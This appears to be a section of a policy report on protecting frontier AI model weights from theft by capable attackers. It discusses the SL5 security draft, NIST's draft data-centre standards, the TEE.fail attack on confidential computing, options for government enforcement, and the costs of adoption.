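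In the post accompanying its 2025 report with Pattern Labs, Anthropic described confidential inference (running a model using confidential computing) as one part of a broader effort to secure its models against increasingly capable attackers. The post does not tie this technical plan to a promise about a particular class of attacker. The TEE.fail attack, which came after the post, makes the physical protection offered by confidential inference look weaker than it did then.

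These positions are more than a year old, and Google has since updated its framework, so a comparison today would need the companies' current documents. Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security leader from Google DeepMind, for contributing to the SL5 draft. This suggests that the companies take state attackers seriously, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse the draft.

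Nevo gives two reasons why companies might promise less than the public would want. A theft can harm many people who are not the company's customers, so the company bears only part of the damage, and a developer that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank paper that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, makes the same argument about underinvestment. It adds that most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. If companies can keep breaches secret, outsiders can't easily check whether they are meeting their commitments.

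### Official recommendations and possible requirements

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson wrote their July 2026 draft for NIST as groundwork for those standards. The draft's recommendations are voluntary for companies.

The draft recommends logging and monitoring activity extensively, requiring human approval for critical actions, and repeatedly checking the identity of every user and device instead of automatically trusting anything inside the network. It suggests that some high-security data centres limit how fast data can enter and leave. For hardware, it recommends confidential computing and a "root of trust", a protected component that checks a machine's software before it runs.

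These measures would help most against remote attackers and insiders who misuse their accounts. The draft covers only the computing environment, so it does not address how to keep intruders away from the machines. Guo and Tomlinson write that confidential computing keeps data isolated from data-centre operators, and they make no exception for physical attacks. The TEE.fail results contradict this claim for an operator willing to open the server.

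Older security standards don't fill the gap, and a data centre could hold all the usual security certificates and still be poorly prepared for model theft. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models, and concludes that they were not designed for this purpose. They rarely recommend sufficient control of electromagnetic emissions outside classified sites. They also pay too little attention to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training to recover from a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the weights, and a long training run produces many.

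The foundation recommends adding AI-specific rules to an existing standard. Thiergart and colleagues do this with a catalogue of security controls that NIST publishes and many high-security organisations use.

A government could also make such rules compulsory. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four options for AI:

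| Approach | Who would take part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Developers who want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Volunteers | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
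| Self-regulation with government help | Companies that choose to | Low | Low | None |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. Only the first option aims to protect every high-risk developer against attacks by states, and it would need a new law from Congress. It would also bring audits, in-person inspections and penetration tests, in which government specialists try to break in. Inspections matter more for physical security than for most other kinds, because a written policy can't show whether technicians are actually escorted or cabinets locked.

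### Whether anyone would adopt SL5

SL5 would be expensive to build and awkward to work under, which could discourage developers from adopting it. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could slow innovation, shut out small firms and make American companies less competitive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view about protecting research ideas from capable states, which could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

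The rules could also interfere with training the largest models. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which requires constantly exchanging huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between Weight Enclaves and admit that their rules may make such training infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they mention carrying updates between sites on physical media once a day.

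They reply that SL5 needs "bold measures", but that developers don't have to work under all of them now. Their aim is to give companies the option of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by preparing in advance the parts that take years, such as buildings and chip designs. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the project, gives a range of three to six months. Until the switch, researchers could go on working much as they do today.

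Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer to need SL5 when it is close to automating AI research. By then, they argue, its best models will provide more value by doing research inside the company than by serving customers, so the developer would lose less by cutting them off from the internet. The strictest rules would apply only inside the Weight Enclaves. AI systems could still write and run experiments in the outer network without the full human review that enclave code needs.

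This answers the complaint about daily inconvenience well, but it is less convincing about money, because the slow parts that a developer must prepare in advance include some of the most expensive ones. A company that builds a shielded facility and never activates it has still paid for the building, while its rivals can save that money, which is the problem Nevo identified. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, without a change of course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

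IAPS reports that companies were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, and that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Tens of billions more might be a large but possible addition for the industry as a whole, especially if a law required every leading developer to pay it or the government contributed. However, the sites being built now were mostly planned before either the SL5 draft or NIST's draft existed.

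Nevo suggests starting with small government-backed facilities that run models but don't train them. Engineers could use these to test equipment and train staff before anyone spends tens of billions, and a developer could move a model there if it turned out to be dangerous after training. He also wants government teams to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using physical intrusion and insiders' credentials as well as hacking.
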